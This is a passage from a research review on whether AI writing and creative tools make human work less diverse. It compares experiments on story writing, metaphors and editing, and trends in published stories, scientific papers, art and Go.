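Even a varied set of stories may not contain the perspectives of the people who wrote them. In the persona experiment, the most distinctive plots came from "Carlos from the Caribbean", and the computer gave them to participants at random. If every writer replaced a personal idea with a random persona's, the set could be just as diverse as before, but the variety would come from a list of traits that a model had put together. Measures of distance between texts can't distinguish this from the case in which people used the plots to say something of their own.

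Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) looked for traces of the writer's background. They had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics connected to their own culture, with or without AI autocomplete. With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans.

The usual measures of diversity could easily miss the loss of a minority's writing style. If one writer in 20 belongs to the minority, fewer than 10% of all pairs of texts include a text by a minority writer, so the mean pairwise distance would barely change even if the minority's style vanished. To detect the loss, researchers have to know who wrote each text and compare the groups directly.

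Jakesch and colleagues found that slanted writing assistants shifted participants' own opinions. Their experiment comes closer to measuring perspectives than a comparison of writing styles does. Anderson and colleagues cite Bhat and colleagues (2023), who found that suggested phrases can alter what people write even when they dislike the suggestions, and Roemmele (2021), who found that reading machine-written text shapes people's ideas even when they use none of it. If these findings hold, rejecting a suggestion does not fully protect a writer from its influence.

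However, a change in average opinion is not yet a loss of diversity. Suppose that opinions run from 0 to 10. If an assistant moves everyone up by half a point, people disagree exactly as much as before. If it instead moves each person a fifth of the way toward its own position, then

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × assistant's position

and the spread of opinions shrinks by a fifth, whatever the assistant's position is. To choose between these cases, researchers would have to record each person's opinion before and after, and check whether those who started furthest from the assistant moved most. They would also have to consider how many different assistants people use. Assistants with opposite slants could push a population apart, while a single popular one would be more likely to draw it together.

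### After people stop using the model

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's ideas stay similar after they stop using a model. Some similarity should remain if the model has changed how they think, but not if they merely borrowed its ideas. In a seven-day laboratory experiment with a follow-up 30 days later, 61 college students produced 3,302 ideas. ChatGPT made their work more creative while they had it. Without it, their creativity returned to its earlier level, but their ideas remained more alike.

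This is worrying because the gain in creativity disappeared when the students stopped using ChatGPT, but the increased similarity of their texts persisted. Secret use of ChatGPT at the follow-up could explain the similarity, but it should also have brought back the gain in creativity. The students may have learned a format from ChatGPT, such as a typical way to phrase or structure an idea, and kept using it. That would increase the similarity measured by an embedding program without narrowing what the students can think of. The 3,302 ideas are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 61 people.

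De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the few studies that gave people new tasks after they had worked with AI, and found a similar carry-over. They told Dolan that the evidence is preliminary and that this possible "rub-off" effect needs more research.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found less reason for concern in a design experiment. Short-term use of generative AI did not broadly change participants' own creative thinking, and people new to such tools improved in divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas) relative to experienced users. But testing each person's thinking can miss the effect that Liu and colleagues reported. If everyone learns the same few tricks from the same chatbot, each person may score as well as before on a creativity test, or better, while their answers become more alike.

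## Experiments that change which part of the work people do

When people decide how to use a model, those who keep control of their work may differ from the others in skill, patience or interest. To find out whether creative autonomy itself preserves diversity, researchers have to assign each participant a part of the work, such as thinking up an idea, writing the text or making the final changes. Three teams did this in 2026, and they seem to disagree about which part matters most.

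### One human role in a chain of AI agents

Li and colleagues divided the writing of a short story into six stages. One contributor planned the story and another wrote it. Then, in each of two rounds, one contributor reviewed the story and another revised it. In four conditions, people took one of the roles (planner, writer, reviewer or reviser) and GPT-4 Turbo took the others. In a fifth condition people took every role, and in a sixth GPT-4 Turbo did. Each condition had about 24 chains (runs through the six stages), spread over four prompts. The study involved 333 people and produced 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately.

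The table shows how diverse the final stories were, measured as the mean pairwise distance between stories written from the same prompt in the same condition.

| Human role | Diversity of final stories (95% interval) | Approximate share of the gap between all-AI and all-human chains that the role closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviser | 0.401 (0.377 to 0.424) | 75% |
| Planner | 0.358 (0.335 to 0.382) | 55% |
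| Writer | 0.278 (0.266 to 0.293) | 30% |
| Reviewer | 0.214 (0.201 to 0.227) | 5% |

(The paper's text once assigns 0.401 to the reviewer, but this is a misprint, since the same sentence gives the reviewer the lowest score.)

The shares are estimates because the diversity scores Li and colleagues report, 0.53 for the all-human chains and 0.19 for the all-AI chains, are averages over the draft and both revisions. Diversity fell by 0.11 from the draft to the final version in the human chains and rose by 0.024 in the AI chains, so the final stories probably scored about 0.47 and 0.20.

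In the first drafts, diversity was about 0.21 higher than in the all-AI chains when a person wrote only the plan, and about 0.18 higher when a person wrote the draft from an AI plan. It was about 0.40 higher when people did both, which is roughly the sum of the two effects. The planner's contribution lasted better through two rounds of AI revision, which reduced diversity by 0.04 in the chains with a human planner and by 0.08 in those with a human writer. Revisers apparently kept most of what the plan had set, such as who the characters were and what happened to them, and changed how the story was told.

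### What revisers changed

Li and colleagues compared how people and GPT-4 Turbo revise stories by having another language model, Grok 4.6, label every change to a story element in the all-human and all-AI chains. Both often introduced new elements. GPT-4 Turbo's other changes mostly paraphrased the text (44% of its changes, compared with few of people's) or added detail. In one paraphrase, it changed "rendering her unseen" to "shielding her from the eyes", which left the traveller just as invisible. People more often removed elements or gave them a new function. One story's ending implied that a woman called Jackie falls from a cliff, and the next reviser had another character catch her.

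Li and colleagues suggest that this paraphrasing made the all-AI chains slightly more diverse as they went on, since embeddings also reflect wording.

The effect of human revision on diversity depended on the drafts people received. In the chains where GPT-4 Turbo had planned and written the stories, the drafts were nearly the same, and human revision raised diversity by 0.23. In the all-human chains, diversity fell during revision, partly because revisers rewrote off-topic stories to fit the prompt. One draft, for example, was about a young man asleep on a bench. The reviser turned the scene into an AI's first moment of consciousness, the subject of the prompt, and readers' creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75 out of 7.

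Reviewers could criticise the story but not change it, and their chains were no more diverse than the all-AI ones at any stage. Li and colleagues say that AI revisers rarely took the advice. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often revisers took it, because they labelled changes only in the all-human and all-AI chains. People's sense of how much they had contributed to the story did not differ detectably between roles, so a feeling of creative control is a poor guide to a person's effect on diversity.

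The effect on quality is less certain. On average, readers rated the all-AI stories at 5.10 for creativity and the all-human ones at 4.35. Among the mixed chains, ratings of the final stories ranged from 4.54 with human revisers to 5.33 with human reviewers. The paper describes human revision as lowering creativity, but the mixed chains did not differ significantly from one another, and those with human revisers did not differ significantly from the all-AI chains.

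### How far to trust the ranking of roles

The revisers had two turns per chain and the planners had one, and the revisers' lead was not quite significant (p = .06), so we can't say that revising is the better use of a person's time. Li and colleagues recruited people for each condition in a separate study instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed. They also dropped 40 of 467 stories, some because the same tale of a dragon and a world without pain appeared in several chains. They suspected an outside source, probably rightly, but removing human stories because they recur raises the measured diversity of human work.

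The model's settings pose a larger problem. GPT-4 Turbo ran with low randomness and a constant seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, so AI planners that received the same prompt were bound to write similar plans. A human planner removes this similarity, but a randomly chosen plan might do the same. When Li and colleagues reran the all-AI chains with more randomness and changing seeds, or with a different persona for each agent, diversity rose but remained below that of the all-human chains. This confirms the gap between people and the model, but not the ranking of the human roles, because they report no such rerun of the mixed chains. In ordinary use, people's requests also differ from the start, which may make a separate human planning stage less important.

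### Editing last or thinking first

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI draft does no harm if a person makes the final edits, as the success of the human revisers might suggest. It used texts that ought to sound personal, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. The 81 participants listed details to include, received a draft from OpenAI's o4-mini, and edited it to reflect their own style. They also wrote other texts of this kind without AI.

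Editing made the AI drafts sound more like the people who edited them. But on a measure designed to recognise authors by their style, the edited texts were still closer to AI drafts than to the same people's unaided writing. They were also closer to other people's edited texts than to their own editor's unaided writing. As a group, the edited texts were more varied than the raw drafts (by 0.69 standard deviations) but much less varied than the unaided texts (by 1.42), so editing seems to have restored about a third of the missing variety. Participants still felt that the edited texts represented their style just as well as the texts they had written alone did.

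The human revisers in the story chains recovered more, though the studies can't be compared directly because one measured meaning and the other style. The instructions also differed. Li and colleagues asked revisers to make the story as creative as possible, and the revisers threw out parts of the plot. Someone who adjusts the phrasing of an acceptable draft is equally free to change it but leaves most of the model's choices in place.

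Thinking before consulting the model doesn't guarantee more varied work either. In Jo and Raghavan's story experiment, everyone had up to five minutes to brainstorm and outline a story before some of them got access to GPT-5 mini, and the assisted stories were still more alike than the unaided ones. Of the people with access, 91% asked the chatbot for at least one complete draft, and a plan can affect such a draft only if the person shares it with the chatbot. In the chains, by contrast, the next contributor always received the plan.

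*Timing Matters* (2025) compared 30 people who used a model from the start with 30 who first thought up ideas alone. Those who began alone had ideas less similar to the model's, but the diversity of ideas did not differ significantly between the two groups. People's ideas can differ from the model's and still resemble one another. With 60 people, the study could also have been too small to detect a moderate difference in diversity.

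### People's metaphors, the model's explanations

Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment, described earlier, separated ideas from their expression more cleanly. About half of the writers were native English speakers, and the others had 34 native languages between them. The table shows the average similarity of each metaphor, without its explanation, to the centre of all the others in its group. Lower numbers mean more diversity.

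| What the model supplied | Native speakers | Non-native speakers | p value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.421 | 0.398 | .003 |
| Metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 | .481 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 | .032 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers, and independent readers rated their metaphors no worse. This is rare evidence that differences between people, and not only between texts, add to collective diversity. Dong and Yakura suggest that other languages supply different stock comparisons and associations. Non-native speakers may also phrase the same comparison less conventionally, which would affect an embedding too.

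When the model supplied the metaphors, both groups' sets narrowed and the non-native speakers' advantage was no longer detectable. The advantage may have survived in part, since it was not significantly smaller than in the group without AI (p = .284).

The non-native speakers who had AI help could talk to the model in their own language and have it translate their answers. The 84 who did so produced the most varied metaphors (0.421, compared with 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English and 0.442 for native speakers, where lower scores mean more variety). The paper recommends late translation as an easy way to protect diversity. But most of the difference is between native and non-native speakers, and participants chose which language to use, so the experiment is weak evidence that switching languages would help.

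The set with AI explanations lost its advantage when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the measurement. Native speakers' similarity scores were then 0.046 higher than without AI, compared with 0.028 higher for those who received complete metaphors. The difference between these increases could be due to chance. The explanations were two or three sentences long and the metaphors only a few words, so the combined measure mostly reflects the part the model helped write.

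### Does polishing make texts more alike?

*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared human texts before and after a model edited them. Texts that models write from scratch have a varied vocabulary and high entropy, meaning they are hard to predict. Editing made the human texts' vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered their entropy, so it did not make them resemble AI-written texts. But it reduced the proportion of content words, such as nouns and verbs, by about three standard deviations.

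*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI edits moved essays in the same direction whichever model was used, and changed the argument as well as the style. The edited essays were less diverse, and in an embedding they occupied a region that contained no earlier human essays. Edited texts can all shift in the same way without becoming more like what a model would write by itself, so researchers who look only for resemblance to AI writing can miss the shift.

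*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that submitted work became more alike in syntax, with no comparable fall in the diversity of meaning. This fits the metaphor experiment, in which people kept their own comparisons but accepted the model's sentences. It fits less well with edits that change an essay's argument. Whether polishing is harmless seems to depend on how much a person lets the model change.

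AI help can benefit individuals most at the same stage where it makes a group's work less varied. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* describes an experiment in which 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county. Some had an image generator while they looked for ideas, some while they carried out the design, some at both stages and some not at all. Help with ideas raised expert ratings of the sketches' novelty by 0.8 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale. Help with execution improved the work of students who weren't studying design, but design students took 57% longer with it and their posters were no more creative. The researchers did not compare the posters with one another, so the experiment can't show how help at either stage affected the diversity of the posters as a group.

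### Can simulated people supply the variety?

Dong and Yakura tested whether models could imitate the differences between people, which would make it possible to add diversity without recruiting anyone. They built a persona for each participant from that person's real age, gender, ethnicity, first language, education, income, politics and use of AI. Three models then answered the same questions in the role of each persona. Every simulated set was less diverse than every human set, including the human set whose ideas came from GPT-4o. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75% of the diversity of people working without AI.

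The researchers then tried to make the models' answers more diverse. They had the personas of people who had used their native language answer in that language and then translate. This raised diversity in all three models, but not to the human level. More randomness also increased diversity, but only up to a point. GPT-4o mini got past that point at the highest setting, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

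The test used favorable technical settings but gave the models little information about the people. The questions were about experiences such as the most boring class participants had ever sat through or the messiest room they had lived in. A person can recall a particular teacher or smell, but the personas contained no memories, only categories such as age and education. The failure shows that such categories capture little of a person's perspective. A persona based on a long interview might do better.

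Each simulated set also came from a single model. Dong and Yakura argue that spreading people across different models would not solve the problem, since all three models fell short, but they did not test a set that combined them. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues combined scientific hypotheses from ten open-weight models with assorted personas. Annotators who sorted 20 of these hypotheses by idea found 7.17 groups on average, almost as many as the 7.50 among hypotheses by people. So a mixture of models can come close to human variety on at least some tasks. The mixture may still not represent anyone's perspective, for the same reason that stories based on randomly assigned AI personas may not.

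### Ideas, drafts and final edits

The main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues compared more ways of dividing the work. The tasks were to propose hypotheses for puzzles, such as stars vanishing one by one from the sky, or to write stories of three to five sentences containing three given words. The researchers split each task into coming up with ideas, drafting an answer and finalising it, and gave each step to a person or an AI agent. They collected about 50 answers for each task under each arrangement, 4,400 in total.

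They also used two kinds of agent. The single-model agent was always Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open-weight model, with no persona. The mixed agent drew at random from five models by different developers and a large collection of personas, such as a crime-novel enthusiast in Washington. The table shows the difference in the diversity of answers between the two when everyone uses an agent, in percentage points, with the diversity of unaided answers set at 100%.

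| Ideas | Draft | Final text | Mixed agent compared with single model: hypotheses | Mixed agent compared with single model: stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | AI (person copies) | +44 | +46 |
| Person | Person | AI | +14 | +18 |
| Person | AI | AI | +13 | +18 |
| AI | AI | Person | +4 | +14 |
| AI | Person | Person | -2 | +8 |

With the single model, copying led to by far the least diversity. Diversity also fell below the human-only baseline when a person finalised the AI's draft and when the AI finalised a person's draft. It stayed close to the baseline or above it when the AI supplied only ideas and people wrote the answers. Reversing those roles gave less diversity on both tasks.

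The choice of agent mattered most when the agent wrote the final text, and least when a person wrote from the agent's ideas. We would expect this if people who write for themselves add enough variety to make up for a uniform source of suggestions. When people copied the mixed agent's answers, personas accounted for more than half of the gain from that agent, and using several models accounted for the rest.

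### Diversity as more people adopt the model

These comparisons assume that everyone uses the agent. To predict what happens when only some people do, Nguyen and colleagues divide pairs of works into three kinds. If a share x of the population uses the agent, two works drawn at random are both unaided with probability (1 - x)², both assisted with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1 - x). Collective diversity is therefore

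D(x) = (1 - x)² · D_H + x² · D_C + 2x(1 - x) · Dis

Here D_H is the diversity of the unaided works, D_C is the diversity of the assisted works, and Dis is the average difference between an unaided work and an assisted one.

Suppose that D_H = 0.6, D_C = 0.4 and Dis = 0.7. The assisted works are more alike than the unaided ones, but they also differ a good deal from them. The formula then simplifies to

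D(x) = 0.6 + 0.2x - 0.4x²

Diversity is 0.6 when no one uses the agent, peaks at 0.625 when a quarter of people do, returns to 0.6 when half do, and falls to 0.4 when everyone does. A city that tracked diversity only during the first few years of adoption might conclude that the agent was making its writers more diverse.

Diversity rises at first whenever Dis is larger than D_H, because each early user adds a work that is unlike most of the others. If Dis equals D_H, the formula reduces to the simpler rule given earlier. If Dis is smaller, diversity starts to fall with the first users. An early rise doesn't necessarily mean that more perspectives are present. In the example, works by the quarter who use the agent resemble one another more than the remaining works do, and the set is more diverse only because the agent users' works form a new cluster.

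In an extra experiment on the hypotheses, Nguyen and colleagues let people choose whether to use AI help. Between 50% and 67% accepted it, depending on the kind of help. Diversity was within three percentage points of the formula's prediction in all three arrangements, even though people who choose AI may differ from those who refuse it. The formula doesn't account for how assisted works might influence people who don't use AI, which could matter once such works are widespread.

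The researchers also use a number λ for the agent's influence on its users. At λ = 0, users' works are as varied as if they had no AI, and at λ = 1, they are like the agent's own. If we treat the assisted works as a mixture of the two, a share λx of all works comes from the agent, and

D = (1 - λx)² · D_H + (λx)² · D_A + 2λx(1 - λx) · D_AH

where D_A is the diversity of the agent's own works and D_AH is their average difference from unaided ones. Only the product λx matters here. An agent that everyone uses with an influence of 0.25 has the same effect as one that a quarter of people copy outright.

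We can read a low λ as a form of creative autonomy, measured over a population. This gives a precise form to the argument from autonomy, which is that the agent's own lack of variety matters less when the agent has less influence. But even when people depend completely on the agent, their work can still be diverse if D_A is high, as with the mixed agent. A version of the formula with two fitted coefficients predicted diversity in arrangements that the researchers had not used to fit it, with an average error of 0.016, about half that of a prediction from the adoption rate alone. The mixture is a crude account of how people write because it treats each work as either wholly human or wholly the agent's, while someone who retells the agent's plot in their own way has produced something in between.

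### Which part should people keep?

The advice from the two studies appears to conflict. Dong and Yakura recommend that people supply the ideas and let the model refine the expression, but Nguyen and colleagues find more diversity when the AI supplies ideas and people write the final text.

The measures might explain this. If diversity scores for whole texts mostly reflect the final wording, they will be higher when people write last, while scores for the idea alone will be higher when people come up with the ideas. The metaphor experiment fits this explanation well, since its result for AI explanations depended on the measure.

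Nguyen and colleagues had three annotators group answers to two of the hypothesis puzzles by idea, ignoring differences in wording. The annotators found 7.67 groups per 20 answers when GPT-5.4 had supplied the ideas and 7.50 when people had worked alone. This suggests that people weren't just rewording the same few AI ideas. The ideas were about as varied in both cases, although two puzzles with 20 answers per arrangement can't rule out a modest loss of variety.

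The human planners in the story chains are the other exception. GPT-4 Turbo wrote every word of those final stories, and the embeddings covered the whole text. Even so, a human plan closed more than half of the gap between the all-AI and the all-human chains. It should have made little difference if such measures reflected only the wording.

A better explanation is that the two teams mean different things by "idea". In the hypothesis and story tasks, the agent gave people phrases of three to five words, which left most of the answer open, and people could ask for more. In the metaphor experiment, the model gave people finished metaphors with explanations, written in the first person so that people could submit them unchanged. That is closer to having the AI draft an answer and a person finalise it, an arrangement in which Nguyen and colleagues also found a loss of diversity.

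Most of the conflict between the two studies disappears when we compare similar divisions of work between people and AI. Both teams found that sets of work became less varied when people started from a finished AI answer. When people supplied the ideas and the model wrote most of the text, the whole texts were more alike than unaided ones in both the metaphor experiment and the story task. Dong and Yakura never tested the arrangement that did best in the other study, in which the AI gave brief suggestions that people had to develop themselves.

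The disagreement seems to depend more on how much of the final work the model's contribution determines than on the brevity of a metaphor, since the hypotheses were only a sentence long. The story experiment by Doshi and Hauser fits this explanation, because a three-sentence idea can determine most of the plot of an eight-sentence story even if a person writes all the words. The explanation still rests on comparing studies with different tasks and models. Researchers could test it by giving people either a short phrase or a complete answer from the same model, having them write the final text in both cases, and counting the distinct ideas.

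For the argument from autonomy, control over a stage therefore preserves diversity only if the person uses it to decide something that later stages keep. Planners did this when they chose the plot, and revisers did it when they replaced one. But reviewers' advice left the stories as uniform as before, and the people who edited wedding vows left much of the model's style in place.

### Would newer models change the results?

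The papers on these experiments appeared in 2026, but the experiments used older models. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, and Dong and Yakura gave their participants a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The single-model agent in the main study by Nguyen and colleagues dates from July 2025.

Newer models are still less varied than people by default. When Nguyen and colleagues took hypotheses straight from GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, the annotators sorted 20 of them into fewer than two groups on average. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories people had posted on Reddit with stories models wrote from the same prompts. The leading commercial models could write stories like the human ones, but each model's stories were more similar to one another than the human stories were.

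The ranking of human roles could change more easily than this gap. A model that acts on criticism would give human reviewers more influence, and a model that follows instructions closely might preserve more of a human plan than one that rewrites heavily.

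## Published writing, research and art since chatbots spread

Researchers can't control who uses AI for published work as they can in an experiment. To study its effects, they have to compare work from before and after AI spread, or work by users and non-users. These comparisons can cover millions of works, but users and non-users differ in other ways too, and much besides AI has changed since 2022. The meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer included a few before-and-after comparisons, for example of essays and artworks, and according to Dolan they showed a small but significant loss of diversity.

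### Stories, news and abstracts over time

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. About 778,000 came from three datasets that track writing from 2018 onward: 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 379,583 articles from the American local news site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers.

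The researchers scored every text on five features of complexity, such as the variety of its vocabulary and the distance between grammatically linked words, then calculated the variance of the scores across each month's texts. This captures only one aspect of collective diversity, because a ghost story and a love story with equally varied vocabularies and equally complex sentences would count as alike.

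In all three datasets, variance began to fall or fell faster after ChatGPT's launch. The abstracts had already been growing more uniform, and their earlier trend would account for more than a third of the later rate of decline. Only the news articles showed an abrupt drop at the launch, which seems early for an effect of AI, since reporters needed time to start using it.

In a second analysis, a Granger test, the share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written helped to predict variance in later months for the stories and the abstracts, beyond what earlier variance predicted. It didn't for the news articles, where the drop had been sharpest. The test shows only that one series helps to predict the other, not the direction of an effect. For the Reddit stories, it used the previous 20 months of both series, so 41 coefficients had to be estimated from 62 months of data.

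Neither analysis includes a group of writers who had no access to AI, so other causes remain possible. The forum may have attracted different members. Several of the complexity measures depend on a text's length, so a change in typical length could alter the variance. Computer scientists increasingly wrote about language models, which would make their vocabulary more similar. The detector rarely mistakes human writing for a machine's, but it is less reliable for texts that people wrote and a model then polished, so undetected AI use is also a problem.

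### The same texts, rewritten by a model

Sourati and colleagues isolated the effect of a model much better in a separate test. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with neutral instructions such as to rephrase the text or improve its clarity. They compared each rewrite with its original, so changes in authors or topics can't explain the result.

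The main finding is that variance in complexity fell by 21% to 50%, which is a fall of 11% to 29% in the standard deviation. Among the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source in the main text, however, one reduction could have been due to chance, and variance rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

The rewrites kept the core content. In 87% of cases the embeddings of the original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95, and four of the researchers who read 20 pairs judged nearly all of them very similar in meaning. But these checks compare each text only with its own rewrite, so they would not reveal a small shift in meaning that moved all the texts in the same direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found such a shift when models edited essays.

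The models also rewrote whole texts, and nobody could reject a change, so the test shows what happens when writers accept all of a model's changes. It makes AI a plausible cause of the trends in published writing, but it doesn't measure how much of those trends AI produced.

### Who seems to be speaking

Suppose a retired miner and a young teacher both write to the council to save a bus route, and give the same reason. The council can tell from their letters that the route matters to two quite different kinds of people. If a model polishes the letters first, they still give that reason, but one person could have written both.

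Sourati and colleagues measured this kind of loss with texts by people whose traits they knew: speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, 2,348 student essays, essays by 57 people reacting to news stories, and posts by 2,691 Facebook users. They trained programs to predict the traits from the original texts, then ran them on rewritten versions. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms. The last column is calculated from the others.

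| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

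The researchers report an average decline of 6% in absolute terms. The programs were not much better than guessing to begin with, so on most traits they lost between a third and a half of their advantage over guessing.

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from how the programs were trained rather than from information missing from the rewritten texts. The rewrites made authors seem older, more often male, less empathetic and more often Democratic, regardless of their actual traits. If every text shifts in the same direction, a program trained on the originals will misjudge many authors even when the differences between them remain. Training new programs on the rewritten texts would show how much information is gone.

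The evidence on particular words is mixed too. In the original speeches, women used more negative-emotion words than men, by 0.25 standard deviations, and rewriting cut the gap to 0.09. Other links barely changed. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that models weakened, but the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. This trivial drop took it below the threshold of statistical significance.

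These traits are not perspectives, though party affiliation and moral values come fairly close. Some of a writer's perspective also shows in their style, such as whom they mean by "we" or whether they treat a policy as a worry or an outrage. Without these cues, a reader still has the writer's claim but knows less about where it comes from. Some writers may be glad to lose the cues, which can expose them to surveillance or discrimination, as Sourati and colleagues acknowledge.

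College applicants write personal statements to show who they are. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* compared essays by 372,793 applicants to four American universities from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. In the rewriting test, by contrast, the style converged while the content stayed the same. The results may differ because applicants also ask a model what to write about. The US Supreme Court also ended race-conscious admissions in June 2023, which changed what applicants had reason to discuss. However, a later version of the study adds controlled experiments in which AI use also led to more varied words and more similar ideas, so AI probably accounts for at least part of the trend.

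### More papers, written more alike

Liu (2026), in *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* ("Is AI making culture and thought more homogeneous?"), a report for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes an analysis of more than 400,000 articles in Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications. After ChatGPT's release, each author published more articles, and the articles became more alike in content and style. Liu doesn't say how large either change was. The articles could have become more alike partly because researchers who can write faster split one project into several similar papers, which could happen even if AI didn't affect anyone's prose.

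*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) identified AI-assisted papers by their vocabulary and measured how similar papers from other countries were to American ones, allowing for differences between countries, fields, journals and years. AI-assisted papers from outside the United States moved closer to the American style after ChatGPT's release, with no such trend before it. The shift was small, and the average similarity score was already above 0.8.

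Those controls make a change of subject or journal a less likely explanation, but authors still chose whether to use AI. Those who did may have been the most eager to reach American readers. American writing was also changing over the same period. If Americans and others both moved toward the style that models tend to produce, their writing would become more similar, which would look like convergence on American style.

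*The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication* (2025) supports that possibility. It found an abrupt and lasting shift toward machine-generated prose in abstracts of economics working papers, which earlier trends did not explain. The timing points to AI, but the paper stresses that although ChatGPT's launch came from outside the profession, economists chose whether to use it, so the shift reflects the choices of those who did.

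### Does AI concentrate science on fewer questions?

Similar prose would matter less if researchers still studied different topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. A language model trained to recognise AI methods from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers that used them. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations.

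To measure breadth, the researchers placed the papers in an embedding space and calculated the "diameter" of the region each batch covered. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

Most of this has little to do with chatbots. The most common methods over the whole period included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which scientists use to analyse data rather than to write. The researchers found a similar pattern in the most recent papers, from the generative AI era, but call that evidence preliminary.

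According to the paper's abstract, AI adoption shrinks "the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but the result comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, not science with AI and science without it. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so two papers drawn at random would both be AI papers about once in 18,000 draws. A narrow cluster that small could make science as a whole narrower only if it drew researchers away from neglected questions, which the 4.63% does not measure. Papers that share any other method, such as electron microscopy, might also cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't use it.

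Hao and colleagues looked for reasons why AI papers cluster. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding hardly mattered, but scientists tended to use AI where the most data was available. They also engaged with one another's work 22% less in AI research, so mutual influence is an unlikely cause of the clustering, and their common use of the available data is a likelier one.

Individual papers that use AI may still be more novel. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research that adopts AI attracts more citations and scores higher on novelty, both in how it combines existing knowledge and in the objects it studies. The benefit depended on how researchers used AI, and was pronounced when they adapted it to their own field. This is compatible with the finding that AI papers cover less ground, because that finding concerns the diversity of the papers as a group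 rather than their novelty.

The references in papers show what researchers drew on. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large preprint repositories for the journal Science and found that researchers who used language models produced more manuscripts and discovered more diverse earlier work. Yan and Ni, in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, found an increase in disruption after 2023, which usually means that later papers cite a work without also citing what it built on. But the range of fields that papers drew on did not widen, and the new combinations came from relatively narrow inputs. The two studies are compatible if chatbots help researchers find unfamiliar papers within their own field. As with the other studies of papers, some of the differences could arise because researchers who already read widely, or already worked in fast-moving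 fields, were more likely to use AI.

### Artists who choose among a model's images

In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than four million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. After artists adopted image generators, their output rose by 25%. Their most original subjects became more novel, but the average novelty of their subjects fell. Their visual style became less novel, both on average and in their most original work. Other users responded best to adopters who explored more novel ideas, regardless of how original those artists had been before. Zhou and Lee conclude that the skills that matter are coming up with ideas and choosing among the generated images.

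Comparing adopters with other artists over time controls for stable differences between them, but people may take up AI when they already want to try something new. Some artists may also have used it without saying so. Peak novelty may have risen simply because an artist who makes 25% more pictures has more chances to make an unusual one, even if their typical picture is no more novel. The study measures novelty, so it doesn't show whether different artists' pictures became more alike.

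People can also reduce variety through the images they choose to build on. On Artbreeder, a site where people make images with AI by remixing one another's work, Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) followed 130,882 lineages of successive remixes. They report that users preferred to remix simpler and less novel images, although the more novel ones led to more popular remixes. The lineages drifted toward a few recurring themes.

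This complicates the argument from autonomy, because the users chose which images to build on and their choices reduced variety. But the generator made some images easier to produce than others, and the site's design affects which images people see. The study can show that people's preferences contributed to the narrowing. Because all the lineages used AI, it can't show whether people remixing drawings by hand would have converged as much.

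### Go before and after AlphaGo

Professional Go has a much longer record. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and many people expected the standard openings to disappear. According to Youngblood and colleagues, professionals departed from known sequences earlier and more often for a time. Shin and colleagues (2023) found that professionals' openings became more novel and better, and that the players were not simply copying the program's moves.

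Beheim (2025) compared the change after 2016 with four centuries of recorded games and found it modest and short-lived. Comparing only the years just before and after 2016 would suggest a large effect of AI. The diversity of openings had peaked in the early 1980s. It was highest when the population of players was of intermediate size, and it declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones, well before any program could beat a professional.

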